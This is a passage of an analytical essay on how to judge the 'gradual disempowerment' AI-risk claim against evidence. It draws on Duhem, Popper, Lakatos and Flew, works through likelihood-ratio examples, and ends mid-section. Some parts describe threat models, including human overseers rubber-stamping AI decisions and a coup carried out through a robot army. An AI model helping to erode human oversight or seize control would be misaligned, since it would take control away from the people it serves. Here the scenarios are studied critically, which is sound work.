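The essay's main example is from 1631, when Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good one, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Each inference may have sounded plausible on its own, which is why Yudkowsky recommends writing predictions down beforehand. An argument about AI could go wrong in the same way. If people count a government ignoring its citizens as evidence of disempowerment, and also count a government paying them generously, on the grounds that it is keeping them docile, then neither observation is evidence of disempowerment.

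Research on chatbot use shows what the rule requires in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of "situational disempowerment" in real use of language models, such as a user coming away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. It also explains how this could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Teams of humans and AIs might produce work that reflects such distorted values and still outcompete human-only teams by being more efficient. Economically and culturally important work would then drift away from what people value.

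Anyone who would cite a rising rate of such conversations as an early sign has to count a flat or falling rate as evidence against the claim. It would not be strong evidence, because *Who's in Charge?* itself describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what happens to one user in one conversation.

A defender of a strict threshold version can consistently avoid the concession by saying that early signs are irrelevant, whether or not anyone finds them. But they can then no longer use any of today's examples as evidence, including the small ways Duvenaud mentions.

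### Whether the measures would have moved

A quiet decade is evidence against the claim only to the extent that the measures would have fallen if people had been losing influence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* describes how geologists faced a version of this problem in the 1890s, while arguing about how large foreign rocks had got to England. If a glacier had carried the rocks, one critic asked, where was the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves at its front? Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a remark he attributed to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

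Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the rocks. Bell objected that such a sea would have left traces in innumerable places, and hardly any had turned up. This was consistent with his earlier argument, because a single ridge can easily be missing, whereas traces of a sea should be everywhere. The philosopher Elliott Sober later put the point in terms of probability. Missing evidence counts heavily when we had good reason to expect it, and otherwise counts so little that people see no harm in saying it doesn't count.

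The same reasoning applies to a measure of influence. Suppose the measure falls below trend in 80% of decades in which people lose influence and, because of recessions or bad data, in 10% of decades in which they don't. Suppose also that the claim makes a loss certain in the decade in question. The probability of a quiet decade is then 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, the same figures used above for the threshold version and for neither. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

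If the measure would detect only half of all real losses, a quiet decade would have a probability of 0.5 under both versions of the claim, and the ratio would rise to 0.56. Even a quiet decade in which AI did most of the work would then lower the two versions' combined probability only from 0.5 to 0.36, instead of to 0.15. If the measure would fall in only 10% of decades with a real loss, the ratio would be one, and ten years of good readings would leave the combined probability unchanged.

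A second measure can help if it tends to miss different losses. Two independent measures that each detect half of all losses give a ratio of 0.25/0.81, or about 0.31. But if both come from the same opinion survey and miss the same losses, the second adds almost no evidence.

Many proposed measures would do badly on this test. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI adoption usually do not separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. Programmers who let AI write all their code, for example, may have lost nothing important. The post suggests adding evidence such as interviews with people who use AI in a given field.

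Duvenaud acknowledged the same difficulty in the 80,000 Hours interview. Several of his colleagues, including the head of the forecasting site Metaculus, are trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters could answer with probabilities. One measure he suggested was the rate of sexually transmitted disease. A sharp fall might mean that people had retreated into virtual reality and stopped meeting each other, but it might equally mean that public health had improved. If both explanations are about equally likely, neither a fall nor a steady rate is much evidence either way.

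He also worried that groups would corrupt the measures that matter most. If the law guaranteed humans a share of national income, hybrids of humans and AI might campaign to count as human. The official human share could then stay high while most of the money went to the hybrids.

In some areas, even careful measurement may detect a loss of human control too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that gradual disempowerment would involve subtle decreases in control, which people might not detect before they had ceded authority. It suggests that methods like those of longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects for years, might reveal the decline in time. If the warning is right, a quiet decade in military command would be weak evidence against the claim. But measures that could miss the decline could not give the claim much support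 either, so a defender who relies on this point needs some other reason to believe it.

The claim's vagueness adds to the problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for adding social domains to more technological accounts of AI risk without working them out in enough detail. Until someone does, nobody can say how far a measure should have fallen by a given year, and critics and defenders will both choose figures that suit them.

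Brewer draws a more constructive lesson from geology. Blueschist, a rock that many geologists think forms only when one tectonic plate slides beneath another, is missing from rocks older than about a billion years. Some geologists conclude that plate tectonics had not started when those rocks formed. Others reply that the older blueschist eroded, that it was destroyed because a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, or that it never formed because conditions were so different. So much of the early record has disappeared that the absence is weak evidence by Sober's standard. Brewer argues that geologists should still take the absence seriously, because it gives them reasons to investigate erosion and the temperature of the early Earth.

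One of the geologists he discusses, Robert Stern, has a test for whether a gap in the record is real. If evidence of plate tectonics survives from before and after a period, any evidence from the period itself should have survived too, unless something unusual destroyed it. Researchers could test measures of influence in a similar way by applying them to countries where people clearly did lose their say, for example after a coup or under an elected government that dismantled the courts. A measure that fell in those countries deserves some trust when it stays level elsewhere. It might still miss a loss caused by AI, which could leave the courts and elections formally intact.

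### When quiet changes the date, and when it reaches the condition

A quiet decade can greatly weaken a dated forecast without affecting the conditional prediction behind it. The forecaster in the earlier worked example, who expected the milestone between 2028 and 2037, would have given the outcome a 60% chance by 2047. If 2037 ends without the milestone and the forecaster shifts the whole range ten years later, that figure falls to 27%. The forecaster can still reasonably predict a 60% chance within ten years after the milestone, because the decade included no years after the milestone to learn from.

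Quiet years after the milestone do count against the conditional forecast. Suppose that AI reaches the milestone in 2028 and people still have their influence in 2038. The forecaster, who gave disempowerment a 60% chance within ten years of the milestone, had given this result a 40% chance, while a rival who gave disempowerment 10% had given it 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so anyone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should now favour the rival by more than two to one. This is strong evidence against the forecast, but it doesn't refute it.

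The conditional can also change before the milestone, if the decade reveals something about the steps between AI's abilities and people's influence.

Institutions may adapt during a quiet decade. Legislatures could give every citizen a share in the returns from AI, or make voting rights harder to remove. Society would then be better prepared when the milestone arrived, and the probability of people losing influence afterwards should fall. The danger may still have been real in 2027, and people may have reduced it since. But a prediction about the ten years after the milestone covers whatever society exists by then, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for adaptation from the start.

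New laws alone don't show that institutions have adapted. Duvenaud expects every politician to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it, because falling behind would put governments at too great a disadvantage. Better evidence would be a government keeping a rule even when doing so was expensive. A law requiring human judges, for example, would not count if it was merely passed before any AI could judge a case, but it would count if the country kept paying for those judges after its neighbours had switched to cheap AI courts.

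Competition could also be weaker than the claim assumes. Duvenaud argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that even a civilisation that loved humans would stop relying on them, because putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would seem irresponsible. Wiblin doubts that the same pressure would be strong enough to make political leaders take away their citizens' freedoms, especially while citizens still had wealth and an interest in defending their rights.

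Researchers have begun to model this disagreement. At a conference that Duvenaud helped organise, a political science student presented work on how competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Other researchers answered with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers reach a stable equilibrium and still spend a lot on welfare. Duvenaud was delighted that someone had stated a position clearly enough for others to rebut it. The model includes only two powers, though, and a third might destabilise the equilibrium.

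A quiet decade could add evidence, but it would be easy to misread. Educated, healthy people are productive workers, so spending on schools and hospitals helps a country compete. If countries that spent heavily on them kept up with their rivals, that would not show that competition is weak, because it is what we should expect before AI replaces those workers if the claim is true. Spending on people who will never work again is a better test. If countries with generous care for the very old did not fall behind, and did not cut that care when rivalry became intense, competition would seem to leave governments more freedom than Duvenaud thinks. But most voters expect to grow old, and they still have jobs that help them press their demands, so even this test would not settle what happens when nobody has a job.

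### The turkey and the chicken

Duvenaud's turkey, which trusts the farmer because it gets fed every day, is a version of an older story. In "On Induction", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell remarked that a subtler idea of how regular nature is would have helped the chicken.

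Russell thought that a good record counts as evidence, although people often tell the chicken story to suggest that it is worthless. He argued that the more often two things have occurred together without exception, the more probable it is that they will do so again. The probability can come close to certainty but never reach it, because the sequence sometimes fails eventually, as it did for the chicken. He added that the probability depends on what else we know. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less confident on learning that colour varies a great deal within many species.

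How much the turkey can learn from being fed depends on what it knows about farmers. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be a pet or to be raised for meat, and knows that farmers always kill meat turkeys on day 100. The first 99 days of meals then give it no evidence about which it is, because farmers feed both. Similarly, under the threshold version, a quiet decade in which AI stays short of the milestone is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

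Now suppose that a farmer who wants meat is equally likely to kill the turkey on any of the first 100 days. Each meal is then evidence that the turkey is a pet. A turkey raised for meat has only a 10% chance of surviving the first 90 days, whereas a pet is sure to. After 90 days, the probability that the farmer wants meat has fallen from 50% to about 9%, and it reaches zero if the turkey is still alive on day 101.

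Duvenaud said that each meal a turkey receives is evidence of the farmer's goodwill and also evidence that the farmer is fattening it. Both can be true only in comparison with a third possibility, such as the farmer having forgotten the turkey, because the meals cannot favour each of the first two explanations over the other. Likewise, generous public services in a decade of rapid automation would be evidence that the government had not already abandoned its citizens, but would not show whether it was answering to them or merely supporting them because doing so cost little.

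The turkey could also look for evidence beyond its own meals, such as what happened to last year's turkeys or the fact that the farmer keeps weighing it. People can similarly look for evidence about how disempowerment would happen, such as how governments funded by oil revenue treat citizens whose taxes they do not need. Such evidence can outweigh a long run of good years or add to the reassurance those years give.

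In the second version of the example, the turkey's chance of being killed is 0.5% on the first day and about 0.9% on day 91, after 90 good days. The turkey now has good reason to think better of the farmer, but its risk is higher because, if the farmer does want meat, few days are left. Similarly, someone could be less convinced of gradual disempowerment after a quiet decade and still think the next ten years are riskier than the last ten, because AI is closer to the milestone.

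## When a condition only protects a theory from refutation

If a decade passes without signs of disempowerment, someone can respond that AI is arriving later than expected. This keeps the claim of gradual disempowerment and gives up an auxiliary hypothesis about timing. Scientists respond similarly when they blame a failed prediction on a faulty instrument or an unnoticed influence, and they are often right. But such an explanation can also be a protective auxiliary hypothesis, which explains away the failure without adding anything testable. Philosophers of science have argued for over a century about how to recognise these hypotheses, and none of their criteria works on its own.

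### Why a failed prediction does not locate the mistake

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book, the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained the basic difficulty with an example from optics. Newton thought that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with some assumptions about how water and air attract the projectiles, this implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds in 1850 and found that light is slower in water. Duhem pointed out that the experiment showed only that at least one assumption in the group was false. The mistake could have been in the assumptions about attraction rather than in the idea that light consists of projectiles.

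A prediction P generally follows from a theory T only together with auxiliary hypotheses A₁ to Aₙ. If P is false, at least one of T, A₁, … and Aₙ must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

Duhem was writing about physics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher Quine (1951) extended the point to everything we believe, including logic and mathematics. He argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their others, for example by deciding that they hallucinated the evidence against it. Philosophers often speak of a "Duhem–Quine thesis", although Gillies points out that the two men defended different theses. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that such theses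 are either true but harmless or dramatic but false. Logic alone rarely forces anyone to abandon a particular hypothesis, but that doesn't make every way of keeping it equally reasonable.

Duhem would have agreed. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory for years with one correction after another, but gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not compel him to, but Duhem thought he would have lacked "good sense" if he had gone on. Good sense is hard to use as a criterion because both sides in a dispute usually claim to have it, as Duhem noted. He blamed vanity and asked scientists to be impartial judges, but this doesn't help much when they disagree about who is being impartial.

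Probabilities can make good sense a little more definite. Suppose that a physicist is 90% confident in a theory and 60% confident in an auxiliary hypothesis, that the two are independent, and that the prediction is bound to fail unless both are true. After the failure, the probability of the theory is

P(T | failure) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A)),

which is 0.36/0.46, or about 78%. The probability of the auxiliary hypothesis drops from 60% to 13%, so the physicist is right to suspect it first. But if the physicist had begun with 60% confidence in each, both would have fallen to 37.5%, and there would be no reason to blame one more than the other. A theory with a long record of successful predictions therefore deserves more protection than a new one. Newton's theory of gravitation had such a record by the 1840s. The claim of gradual disempowerment, which is less than two years old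 in its present form, does not.

### One rescue that worked and one that failed

In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently suggested that the gravity of an unseen planet was pulling it off course. Le Verrier worked out where this planet should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky with a telescope in Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the predicted position.

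Le Verrier tried the same solution again in 1859. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and it was shifting by about 38 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the known planets could explain. (The modern figure is 43, a little over a hundredth of a degree.) Le Verrier suggested that another planet, or a group of smaller bodies, orbited between Mercury and the Sun. A French country doctor then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier believed him. The supposed planet was called Vulcan, and astronomers looked for it for decades, particularly during eclipses. Several thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit without another planet.

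Both times, Le Verrier defended the same theory after a failed prediction by proposing an unseen planet. Under a rule against all such rescues, astronomers would not have looked for Neptune. Judging rescues by whether they turned out to be true would exclude Vulcan, but nobody could have done that in 1859.

Vulcan was a respectable hypothesis, though false, because astronomers could work out from it where to look and what they should see. It would have become a protective auxiliary hypothesis if its supporters had responded to each failed search by proposing a planet that was harder to detect, until no observation could count against it. Other attempts to save Newton's theory could also be refuted. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This would have explained Mercury's orbit, but it also changed the predicted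 orbit of the Moon, and more accurate calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled it out.

### Popper's objection to rescues after the event

Popper wanted social scientists to make conditional predictions, but he was also suspicious of what people do when such predictions fail. In his lecture *Science* (1957), he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case immediately, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. Popper suspected that the earlier cases were no better as evidence, because Adler could have interpreted any behaviour in the same way. The theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who risks his life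 to save one, since either might feel inferior and need to prove that he dares to do such a thing.

Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars near the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the astronomers who checked in 1919 had found no shift, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

Popper thought that Marx's theory of history started out more like Einstein's theory than Adler's, because some of its early predictions, such as those about the character of the coming social revolution, were testable. Those predictions turned out to be false, but Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper accepted that people can always rescue a theory in this way, but he objected that doing so lowers, or even destroys, its scientific status, because the rescued version no longer rules out anything that could happen.

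A ban on all hypotheses added after the event would have excluded Le Verrier's proposal of Neptune. Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* avoids this problem by accepting auxiliary hypotheses that make a theory easier to test. Le Verrier's hypothesis did this because the theory now made a claim about a particular part of the sky as well as about Uranus.

Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, objected that Popper's standard doesn't fit how scientists behave, because they rarely abandon a good theory when some facts contradict it. When Newton published his theory, everyone knew that it could not properly explain the Moon's motion. His followers would have been wrong to give it up, because the main error was in the calculations, as Alexis Clairaut found in 1749. Popper wanted Marxists to say in advance what would make them give up Marxism. Lakatos thought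 that some Newtonians would have been just as puzzled by the same question about Newton.

### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

Lakatos therefore proposed judging a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. When predictions fail, supporters instead change the auxiliary hypotheses around the core, which Lakatos called the protective belt. In Newton's case, the belt included assumptions about the number of planets and how the atmosphere bends light. Lakatos accepted the refusal to give up the core, and judged a programme by whether changes to its belt lead to new discoveries.

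In a progressive programme, the theory predicts facts that nobody expected, and at least some of the predictions come true. One of Lakatos's examples is the comet that Edmond Halley identified using Newton's theory, which returned when both men were long dead. Lakatos exaggerates when he writes that Halley calculated the return to the minute. Halley gave only an approximate date, but few people at the time would have expected a comet to come back at all. In a degenerating programme, supporters change the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses only to accommodate facts that are already known.

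Marxism is Lakatos's example of degeneration. According to him, Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. When workers in rich countries became better off, Marxists explained it with a theory of imperialism, and they also found explanations for the revolution in backward Russia, the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague, and the conflict between the Soviet Union and China. Lakatos had personal reasons to dislike these explanations, as he had fled Hungary in 1956 when Soviet tanks crushed the uprising (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). But his complaint applies even if some of them were true, because they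 all came after the events they explained and, in his view, led to no successful predictions of anything new.

It can be hard to say what counts as new. Astronomers had known about the excess shift in Mercury's orbit for more than 50 years when Einstein explained it, yet physicists rightly regard the explanation as strong support for his theory. A common justification is that Einstein neither designed his theory to fit Mercury's orbit nor adjusted it afterwards to do so. On this view, a known fact can support a theory only if the theory's author didn't use that fact to build it. Outsiders often find this hard to establish, which is a practical reason for publishing predictions in advance.

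Lakatos illustrates another difficulty with a story about an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling it off course, and astronomers spend three years building a telescope to look for it. They find nothing, so the physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet. A satellite fails to find the cloud. The physicist then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no such field. Each suggestion is as testable as Neptune was, so anyone who considered them one at a time would have no grounds for complaint, even though the physicist has been wrong three times in a row. Excuses therefore have to be testable, and some of them also have to turn out to be right.

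Lakatos did not say how many failures are too many. He accepted that new programmes may take decades to produce results and that a degenerating one may recover, and he thought it was not dishonest to stay with such a programme and try to improve it. The chemist William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him for a century, until physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Anyone who had stuck with Prout's idea until then would have been largely vindicated.

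The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this leniency leaves Lakatos's standards with no practical force, because supporters who are allowed to wait can always wait longer. Lakatos did require them to keep a public record showing how many predictions have failed. That record helps outsiders who have to decide now whether to rely on a forecast. A funding agency or a parliament can treat a programme as unsuccessful so far without proving that it will never recover.

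### How a claim can lose its content gradually

A series of small changes to a theory can leave nothing of the original claim. The philosopher Antony Flew illustrated this in his 1950 paper *Theology & Falsification* with a story about two explorers who find flowers and weeds growing in a jungle clearing. One of them thinks a gardener must tend it. They keep watch but see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nobody touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer then says that the gardener is also intangible, has no scent and cannot feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

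Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". He argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so someone whose claim is compatible with everything that could happen has asserted nothing. The first qualification in the story was still reasonable, because an invisible gardener could have set off the fence. The later ones removed every remaining way of detecting the gardener. Le Verrier's hypothesis, by contrast, gave astronomers something else to look for.

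Flew was criticizing religious belief, and two other philosophers replied to him in the same symposium (Flew, Hare and Mitchell 1971). R. M. Hare conceded that Flew was right about assertions but argued that some important attitudes are not assertions. He imagined a lunatic who believes that all university teachers want to murder him and regards every kindness from them as cunning. No evidence can change the lunatic's mind, yet he clearly differs from people who trust their teachers. Hare's reply doesn't help someone defend a prediction, because a prediction has to be an assertion.

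Basil Mitchell's reply is more relevant. During a war, a member of the resistance meets a stranger who claims to lead it and asks to be trusted whatever happens. The member is deeply impressed and agrees. Later, he sometimes sees the stranger helping the resistance and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. He still believes the stranger is on their side, but he admits that the arrests count against this belief. Mitchell thought nobody can say in advance how long such trust can last before it becomes silly.

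Mitchell was right that evidence can count against a belief without being decisive. A likelihood ratio between zero and one represents such evidence. But the man in the story had promised to trust a particular person, and a forecaster has made no such promise. Forecasters who ask others to act on a prediction can say beforehand how much less confident they would be after five or ten years of evidence against it, even if they can't name a year in which they would give it up entirely.

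### Laws that hold "other things being equal"

Many useful generalisations have an unspoken qualification. Economists say that when demand for a product increases and supply stays constant, its price will rise *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal", because a natural disaster or an outbreak of irrational behaviour could prevent the rise. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) discusses a dilemma about such laws. The law is false without the qualification, but with it the law may mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

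In 1995, the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that an exception to a law is excusable only if its cause also explains something else. For example, a heated metal bar should expand, but it may not if someone is hammering on both ends. The hammering is an acceptable excuse because it also explains the noise and the dents. An invisible force would not be acceptable if its only effect were to stop this bar from expanding on this occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), their view is that anyone who asserts such a law promises to be able to name the factor responsible whenever the law fails.

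Pietroski and Rey did not require a complete list of exceptions in advance. This is an advantage in economics or politics, where nobody could write one. Their account would also have allowed the appeal to Neptune, which explained both Uranus's path and the point of light that Galle saw.

Earman and Roberts object that the proposal allows absurd laws, such as "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity." A rubber ball does not conduct electricity, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other things about it, such as how it responds to heat. Every other exception also has an independent explanation, so the law satisfies the proposal, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Pietroski and Rey could require the first property to be relevant to the second, but Earman and Roberts suspect that we cannot explain this kind of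 relevance without already knowing what a law is.

The objection defeats Pietroski and Rey's proposal if, as they intended, a good excuse for every exception shows that a law is true. The objection is much weaker if we use their proposal only to reject bad excuses. Regardless of the sphere example, a factor that explains nothing except the failed prediction is still suspicious.

Another philosopher, Marc Lange, defended open-ended qualifications by arguing that experts share an understanding of what counts as interference, even if they could never write all of it down. Earman and Roberts answer that astrologers also claim to know, through skills that outsiders lack, when the stars determine someone's personality and when they do not. A whole scientific community could quietly change its mind about what counts as interference as new results came in. The only protection Earman and Roberts see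 is to state what a law claims before anyone tests it. In a later paper, Earman, Roberts and Smith suggest that scientists who write "ceteris paribus" are often pointing to some more precise claim. If so, a critic can reasonably ask for that claim.

### Five tests for a condition

These arguments suggest five tests for a condition that someone attaches to a prediction:

1. The forecaster stated the condition before seeing the evidence.
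2. Observers can check whether the condition held without looking at the outcome.
3. The condition has a limit in time or degree.
4. The condition yields a further prediction, which could turn out to be false.
5. The forecaster applies the condition equally to favourable evidence.

For example, a manufacturer predicts that, in a normal summer, a tomato bed treated with its fertiliser will produce at least 20% more than an untreated bed beside it. A gardener tries it, and the two beds produce the same amount. The manufacturer replies that the summer was too dry for the roots to absorb the fertiliser.

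If the manufacturer stated on the packet that the fertiliser needs at least 200 mm of rain between May and August, and less than that fell, the prediction did not apply to this summer. If the manufacturer mentions rain only after the harvest, the prediction on the packet has failed, though the explanation may still be correct. Le Verrier also proposed his planet only after Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. The astronomers' earlier prediction was still wrong, and the support for his hypothesis came from Galle's later observation. Similarly, a manufacturer who adds a condition about rain should count this summer as a failure of the old prediction and wait for new evidence about the revised one.

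A gardener can check a condition about rainfall without looking at the tomatoes. A condition such as "unless the growing conditions were unsuitable for the product" would be much worse if the only sign of unsuitable conditions were a disappointing harvest, because no harvest could then refute the manufacturer's prediction of more tomatoes.

The 200 mm figure is a limit in degree. Without it, the manufacturer could call almost any summer too dry. The claim should also have a limit in time, such as a promise to withdraw it after three summers with enough rain and no improvement. Otherwise the manufacturer could keep asking for one more summer, as Feyerabend feared supporters of a failing research programme would.

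If drought was the problem, the fertiliser should work in a dry summer when the gardener waters both beds. This further prediction could easily fail, and it is a better test than looking for other effects of the drought. Suppose the fertiliser is really just coloured water. If the neighbour's beans wilted too, that would confirm that the summer was dry, and Pietroski and Rey would have to accept drought as an independent cause. But the wilted beans are no more evidence about whether the fertiliser works than a rubber ball's molecules are about whether round things conduct electricity. Watering both beds tests whether drought was hiding a real effect, and coloured water would probably fail that test. The further prediction should therefore concern the link between the condition and the outcome, as well as whether the condition held.

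Equal treatment matters because a one-sided rule can make a useless product look fairly good. Suppose the treated bed does at least 20% better by chance in 30% of summers, and half of all summers are dry, regardless of how the beds do. In 20 summers, the product would have about 6 successes and 14 failures, with 7 of the failures in dry summers. A manufacturer who excuses those 7 failures but keeps every success can advertise 6 successes in 13 summers, or 46%. Excluding all the dry summers would leave 3 successes in 10, the rate expected from chance. The one-sided exclusion also violates Yudkowsky's rule that expected evidence must balance out, since a dry summer cannot be irrelevant only when the product fails.

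Some tests are stricter than others. A condition that fails the first can recover by passing the fourth, as Neptune did. Failing the second is more serious, because nobody can ever establish whether the condition held. A condition can also pass every test and still be false. If the manufacturer states the rain requirement in advance and the watered beds then do no better in a dry summer, drought was a legitimate but incorrect explanation.

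A manufacturer could also pass most of the tests every year and still deserve little trust. Suppose it blames drought after the first summer, cold nights after the second and acid soil after the third. Each time, the gardener corrects the problem the next summer, and the fertiliser still makes no difference. The gardener has no proof that the next explanation will be wrong too, but has good reason to stop buying the fertiliser.

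## Defences of the claim, tested one by one

"Gradual Disempowerment" appeared in January 2025, so nobody has yet had to defend its claim after a decade without disempowerment. But the paper and other writing by people who worry about AI already contain most of the replies that a defender might give in 2036. There are six main replies. Each is a fair condition rather than an excuse if it meets the standards applied to the fertiliser manufacturer: the defender must state the condition in advance, let others check it, set a limit, make a further prediction and treat favourable evidence the same way.

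### "AI cannot yet replace most human work"

The clearest published example of this reply comes from the related debate over whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Critics of that idea point out that today's AI models hardly ever plot against people. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that no known model could survive without humans or take over, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing. Someone defending gradual disempowerment could similarly say that people still have influence because employers and governments still need them.

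A defender can legitimately say that the milestone has not been reached if they named a level of capability beforehand and outsiders can see that AI has not reached it. Suppose a defender writes in 2027 that the danger begins when AI can complete 80% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If the best score in 2036 is 50%, the ten years after the milestone have not started. But if the score passed 80% in 2028 and the defender then says that freelance projects were never a good measure of human work, the condition has become an auxiliary hypothesis that protects the claim from refutation.

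The reply also has consequences that people could check before the milestone. AI will probably be able to replace workers in some occupations long before it can replace most workers. If people have influence because others need them, translators or illustrators might lose theirs first. Their strikes should stop working, and officials should become less willing to meet their professional bodies. A defender could object that these workers still vote in a state that needs everyone else. That would explain why they kept their political rights, but not why their strikes still worked.

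### "AI can do the work, but organisations are slow to use it"

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud agreed with Wiblin that mass unemployment might take a while and that this would only be a delay. A defender who cites slow adoption in 2036 would therefore not be inventing the condition after the fact. But neither man said how long the delay could last, and without a limit, defenders could use it to excuse any number of uneventful years.

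The reply that adoption is slow weakens another part of the claim, because each year that capable AI goes unused is some evidence that competition is weaker than Duvenaud thinks. The defender therefore needs to identify a specific obstacle, such as an electricity shortage or a licensing law, and show that it held back firms that wanted to use AI. Otherwise, the reply only restates the delay it is supposed to explain.

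Obstacles differ between industries and countries, which makes the reply testable. Where an obstacle disappears, adoption should follow within a few years, and people's influence should start to fall after that. Firms that keep humans in charge should also lose customers. If an insurer with human claims handlers still had its market share five years after its rivals had automated, that would be evidence against the reply. Customers might be paying extra to deal with a person, but that would mean some people were still needed.

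### "People are better off, but they have less say"

The original paper distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment, so a defender can use this reply without changing the claim. Duvenaud illustrates the distinction with the English monarchy, whose kings once owned everything and had absolute power but ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. The change might not be visible from the palaces alone, but it is clear from legislation, since no British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708.

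The reply is legitimate if the defender accepts a measure of influence separate from income and agrees that people have not been disempowered if that measure holds steady. But if the defender counts poverty as evidence of disempowerment and says that wealth hides it, the reply protects the claim from being disproved.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud also predicted that if people's only income were a payment from the state, many would feel forced to become full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to favour their group. He said politics would become unstable, and governments would have a reason to weaken their citizens' hold on power. A decade in which most people lived on state payments and few lobbied for more would count against this prediction.

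But Duvenaud also allows for a long comfortable period. Together, these two expectations are consistent with both a turbulent decade and a calm one. A defender should say in advance which to expect and for how long.

### "The measures no longer mean what they used to"

Duvenaud worried that human-AI hybrids might inflate the human share of national income, but added that they might be impressive successors who deserved to count as human. In that case, even an accurate figure would not show whether humanity had lost out or built something better. More generally, he said that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment".

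This reply is reasonable if the defender can point to the corruption itself. For example, if a law changed the official definition of a human in 2033, statisticians could keep publishing the share under the old definition, and the reply would apply only to the official measure and only from 2033. But if the steady figures are the only evidence that someone has tampered with them, the reply merely protects the claim from refutation. A defender who dismisses a measure as too ambiguous while it is steady cannot cite it once it falls.

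Someone who thinks the official figures hide a loss of control should expect a better test to reveal it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending people who supervise AI some decisions they ought to reject, to check whether they merely approve whatever it decides. Suppose a welfare office plants 100 clearly mistaken refusals among the cases its staff review. If the staff catch 85 of them in 2028 but only 30 in 2035, human oversight has weakened, even though a human still signs every decision.

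A commenter on the post warns that this kind of test would miss some failures. For example, an organisation might not act on an error its staff had identified, for fear of liability. The welfare office should therefore also record how many of the planted mistakes it corrects. If it still catches and corrects 85 after years of automation, the defender can no longer say that the figures hide a loss of control there.

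### "A coup or an AI takeover came first"

Duvenaud expects a faster loss of control to cut the gradual process short. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said automation would make a coup easier. Today, if someone announces on the radio that they are the new president, people can call soldiers they know and find out that it isn't true. If a few administrators controlled a robot army, there would be no soldiers to call, and the plotters would not need to win any over.

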